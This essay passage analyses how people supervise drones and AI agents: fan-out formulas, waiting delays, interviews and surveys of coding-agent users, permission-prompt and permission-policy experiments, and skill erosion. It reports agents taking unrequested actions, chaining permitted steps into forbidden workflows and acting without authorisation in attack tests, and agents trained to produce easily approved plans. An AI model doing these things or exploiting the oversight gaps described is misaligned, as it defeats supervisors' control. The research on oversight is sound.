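A machine's time alone ends when its performance drops below an acceptable level. Suppose Ruth also directs drones that survey the flood. Each drone flies usefully for nine minutes and then needs new instructions, which take her a minute to give. While one drone flies, she has time to instruct nine others, so she can supervise ten.

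Each drone takes a tenth of Ruth's time, so ten drones would keep her busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit would let Ruth supervise seven drones.

The time a robot can run alone and the effort of interacting with it are both hard to measure. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so it can run alone for longer without being any more useful. A user who distrusts a robot will step in sooner, which shortens the measured time alone. Interventions consist mostly of thinking, which nobody can time directly. Olsen and Wood therefore use the equation in reverse in *Fan-out*, measuring the robots' activity and the fan-out to calculate the interaction effort.

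The two inputs also depend on each other, which matters a lot for AI agents. If a coding agent works alone for 30 minutes and Ruth needs 10 minutes to review the result, she can handle four such agents. If a better agent works for an hour but produces twice as much code to read, she can still handle only four. Longer runs help only if review time grows more slowly than running time.

### When the machines have to wait

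Cummings and Mitchell add waiting to the formula. A machine may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. Each intervention also takes longer if she has to remember what the machine was doing. In Ruth's case, with invented delays, the estimate falls quickly:

| What the estimate includes | Minutes per intervention | Drones |
|---|---|---|
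| Giving instructions | 1.00 | 10 |
| Plus 30 seconds to regain the thread | 1.50 | 7 |
| Plus 45 seconds while Ruth helps another drone | 2.25 | 5 |
| Plus 45 seconds before she notices the problem | 3.00 | 4 |

Cummings and Mitchell applied the formula to a simulator in which each operator supervised four unmanned aircraft attacking air defences. The aircraft followed prepared routes, and the operators replanned when something unexpected happened. Including the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number that one person could supervise by up to 67%, mainly because operators were slow to notice that an aircraft needed attention. Even for highly automated aircraft that needed the operator only when something unusual happened, the prediction fell by 36%. An on-the-loop system reduces the queue for the supervisor's attention, but she may still fail to notice a problem.

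These predictions come from a simulator that always had four aircraft, so nobody tested how many an operator could handle. Cummings and Mitchell describe their formula as an upper limit, not a forecast.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* seems to contradict their result. In its analysis and simulations, the largest manageable team was always at least as large as the standard estimate. The disagreement is probably about whether waiting matters. If every drone needed Ruth exactly every nine minutes, an eleventh drone would only lengthen the queue. But real intervals vary, so sometimes no drone needs her, and an extra one would give her useful work. The team then surveys more ground with twelve drones than with ten, although each drone waits longer. Longer waits are fine for mapping fields, but not for aircraft with deadlines to meet.

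### Work that override counts miss

The formula treats supervision as a series of interventions. Developers describe something broader. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. They described four kinds of work:

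- Before giving the agent a task, they set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and maintained a file of standing instructions.
- They planned the work with the agent, splitting it into small pieces and sometimes writing the crucial lines of code themselves.
- They watched the agent work, though rarely, and mostly by glancing at its activity.
- They reviewed the result afterwards, which was the work they discussed most.

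An override log wouldn't record most of this. It also wouldn't show that some developers reread all the code after each correction in case the agent had changed something else. One developer said that redirecting an agent midway didn't work, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again, which the log would record as a single interruption.

To save time when reviewing, the developers assumed that the agent had followed its plan, accepted code that passed its tests, skimmed, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. But accepting code because it passes its tests is risky. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers missed most of the defects that the built-in tests didn't catch.

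*Let the Agent Do It?* provides figures from a larger group. Its researchers interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about oversight. Respondents could choose more than one approach:

| How they oversee agents | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
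| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

The 69.2% is compatible with the low interruption rates in agent logs, since the survey asked what people do, not how often they do it. The respondents were also volunteers reporting on their own behavior, and they may have overstated how careful they are.

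People stop reading an agent's reasoning mainly because there is too much of it. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skimp on or skip it because of time, fatigue or information overload. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something planned to read nothing and just test the result. Another complained that following the agent too closely turned them into "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user. Once an agent has performed reliably, 31.8% watch it less closely, although 70.1% pay more attention when the work is important or risky.

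Careful reading can help, but it takes time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests requests that look harmless on their own. In one, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, so an ordinary permission prompt shows nothing wrong.

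Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16.3 seconds per decision. A fuller display, which connected the request to the agent's earlier steps and the user's instructions, reduced unsafe approvals to 24.2%. But decisions took 33.2 seconds, the average score on a workload questionnaire rose from 27.3 to 43.0, and volunteers approved slightly fewer of the safe requests. A plain log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, so most of the benefit came from having the facts. The difference between the log and the fuller display could be due to chance.

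If an agent runs for five minutes between requests, the standard formula gives about 19 agents per person with the ordinary prompt and 10 with the fuller display. But a supervisor using the ordinary prompt approves more than twice as large a share of the unsafe requests as one using the fuller display.

### Who decides when the supervisor steps in?

In the simplest arrangement, the supervisor decides when to step in, but she has to notice the problem first. The agent can instead ask for her attention, which works only if most of its requests deserve an interruption. Wilkins and colleagues cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false. Their monitoring aids estimated how valuable each alert would be to the user and sent only the valuable ones. Experts judged fewer than 10% of the alerts unwanted, though that figure doesn't cover problems the aids failed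 to report.

A fixed rule can also trigger the handover. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row. Such a rule is predictable, but it doesn't account for whether the supervisor is free or how much harm a delay would do.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), weigh the harm from delay against the risk of a worse decision. Suppose the planner has a 20% chance of sending Carla down the wrong road, which would waste 60 minutes, while Ruth would get it wrong only 5% of the time. Asking Ruth then saves nine minutes on average, so if Carla stands still until Ruth replies, asking is worthwhile only if the reply is likely to take less time than that. The planner can also take the decision back if Ruth doesn't answer, or rearrange other people's work to give her more time. Scerri and colleagues' method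 chooses among sequences of such steps.

A supervisor may also fail to step in when she should. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) calculates when a machine can rely on a human to override it. The threshold for the probability that the human steps in is her switching cost divided by the sum of her and the machine's switching costs. If Ruth's cost of taking over is equivalent to three minutes and the planner's cost of making a request is equivalent to two, the threshold is 60%. If human control would be worth these costs but Ruth would step in less than 60% of the time, the planner should request a handover instead of waiting for her to override it.

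Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated drone descending to a set height, with a simulated human whose readiness to intervene they fixed in advance. The total penalty for control errors and switching was 6% lower than with the human always in control and 11% lower than with the machine always in control. (Their conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which don't match their table.) A rule that handed over control whenever the error passed a fixed limit did worse than leaving either the human or the machine in charge throughout. They tried only one limit, so the rule might have done well with a better-chosen one.

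In practice, the machine would have to estimate how likely Ruth is to step in. Banik and Hovakimyan propose using the share of past opportunities in which the person overrode the machine. But that share could be low because the machine rarely gave the person a reason to override it. An attentive supervisor of a good machine would then look inattentive.

### Permission rules written in advance

Rules written in advance should save the supervisor from making the same decision repeatedly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment, publishing the planned analysis before collecting the data. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions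 or buying a lounge pass.

One group approved every action individually. For the second group, a language model allowed eight actions automatically and sent the other ten to the group to decide. The last group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve each action | Model reviews first | Rules in advance |
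|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved, of those prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people who reviewed each action individually. They also blocked 14.5 points fewer than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

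Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is less clear why people with rules approved so much when asked. Some of the strictest people had chosen "never" and so didn't see the prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But that can't explain why people with rules blocked a smaller share overall, because that share includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Nineteen of the 35 people with rules joined after random assignment had ended, but the gap was slightly larger without them. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment can't test this, though people in all the groups reported feeling in control.

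Some approvals may also have been sensible. All 31 people with rules who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so, and many travellers would welcome that call. Excluding that call, people with rules still approved 61% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 32% for people who decided on each action individually.

The rules saved little time on the first day. People with rules spent 128.8 seconds on supervision in total, compared with 142.1 for people who approved everything, and the difference could be due to chance. Judging from Yan's figures, writing the rules took about 31 of those 128.8 seconds. On a similar second day, with the rules already written, the saving could grow from 13 seconds to about 44. But a rule that always returns the decision to the user saves no time on the actions it covers.

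### Does supervising erode the skills it needs?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared for the rare cases the machine can't handle.

They add that training could make the problem worse. A developer who no longer writes much code gets worse at judging it and starts approving plans because they read well. If a company then trains its agents to produce whatever users approve, the plans become easier to skim. Users examine them even less, so their approvals become an even less reliable guide to quality.

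*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no new experiment. It cites research linking long use of AI and other automation to weaker skills and less critical thinking. It also cites interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, including Passi, who co-wrote both papers. One developer they interviewed described their understanding of agent-written code as "very surface level". But some of the cited research studied people using AI for tasks such as writing an essay, not people supervising agents for months. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. That study was too small to rule out an effect, but it gives no sign of rapid decline.

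Fatigue can look like lost skill. Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command less often late in a session, but they are very unlikely to have forgotten how to read commands by then. A break might help them, while a developer who hasn't written code for two years would need practice.

One reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that people could supervise well if they intervened less often and at better moments. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. Among other measures, they recommend clear limits on what an agent may do alone, reviews that group related actions, and automatic checks for anything that needs no judgement. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, software blocked any action that it recognised as a violation or couldn't assess. Two test agents then carried out unauthorised actions in 6 and 7 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52 and 58, but each also completed four fewer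 legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the uncertain cases to a person, who would then see few requests, most of which would need human judgement.

The timing of reviews matters too. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, described in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48 participants preferred confirming steps during a task to confirming only at the end, when one early mistake might mean starting again. In *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) recommend planning when people should intervene, especially in high-impact decisions, though they base this on a literature review and expert workshops.

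Fewer interventions would reduce fatigue, but they would also give the supervisor less practice, which was Bainbridge's original concern. If Ruth decides two hard cases a day instead of 50 mostly easy ones, she has more time for each but sees much less of the planner's ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also recommend regular work without AI, and planted errors to test whether supervisors are still paying attention. Planted errors could also train supervisors if they quickly learn what they missed, since such feedback seemed to help the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such testing is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge supervisors' performance. And if Ruth practises by working without the planner one day a week, somebody else has to supervise it that day.
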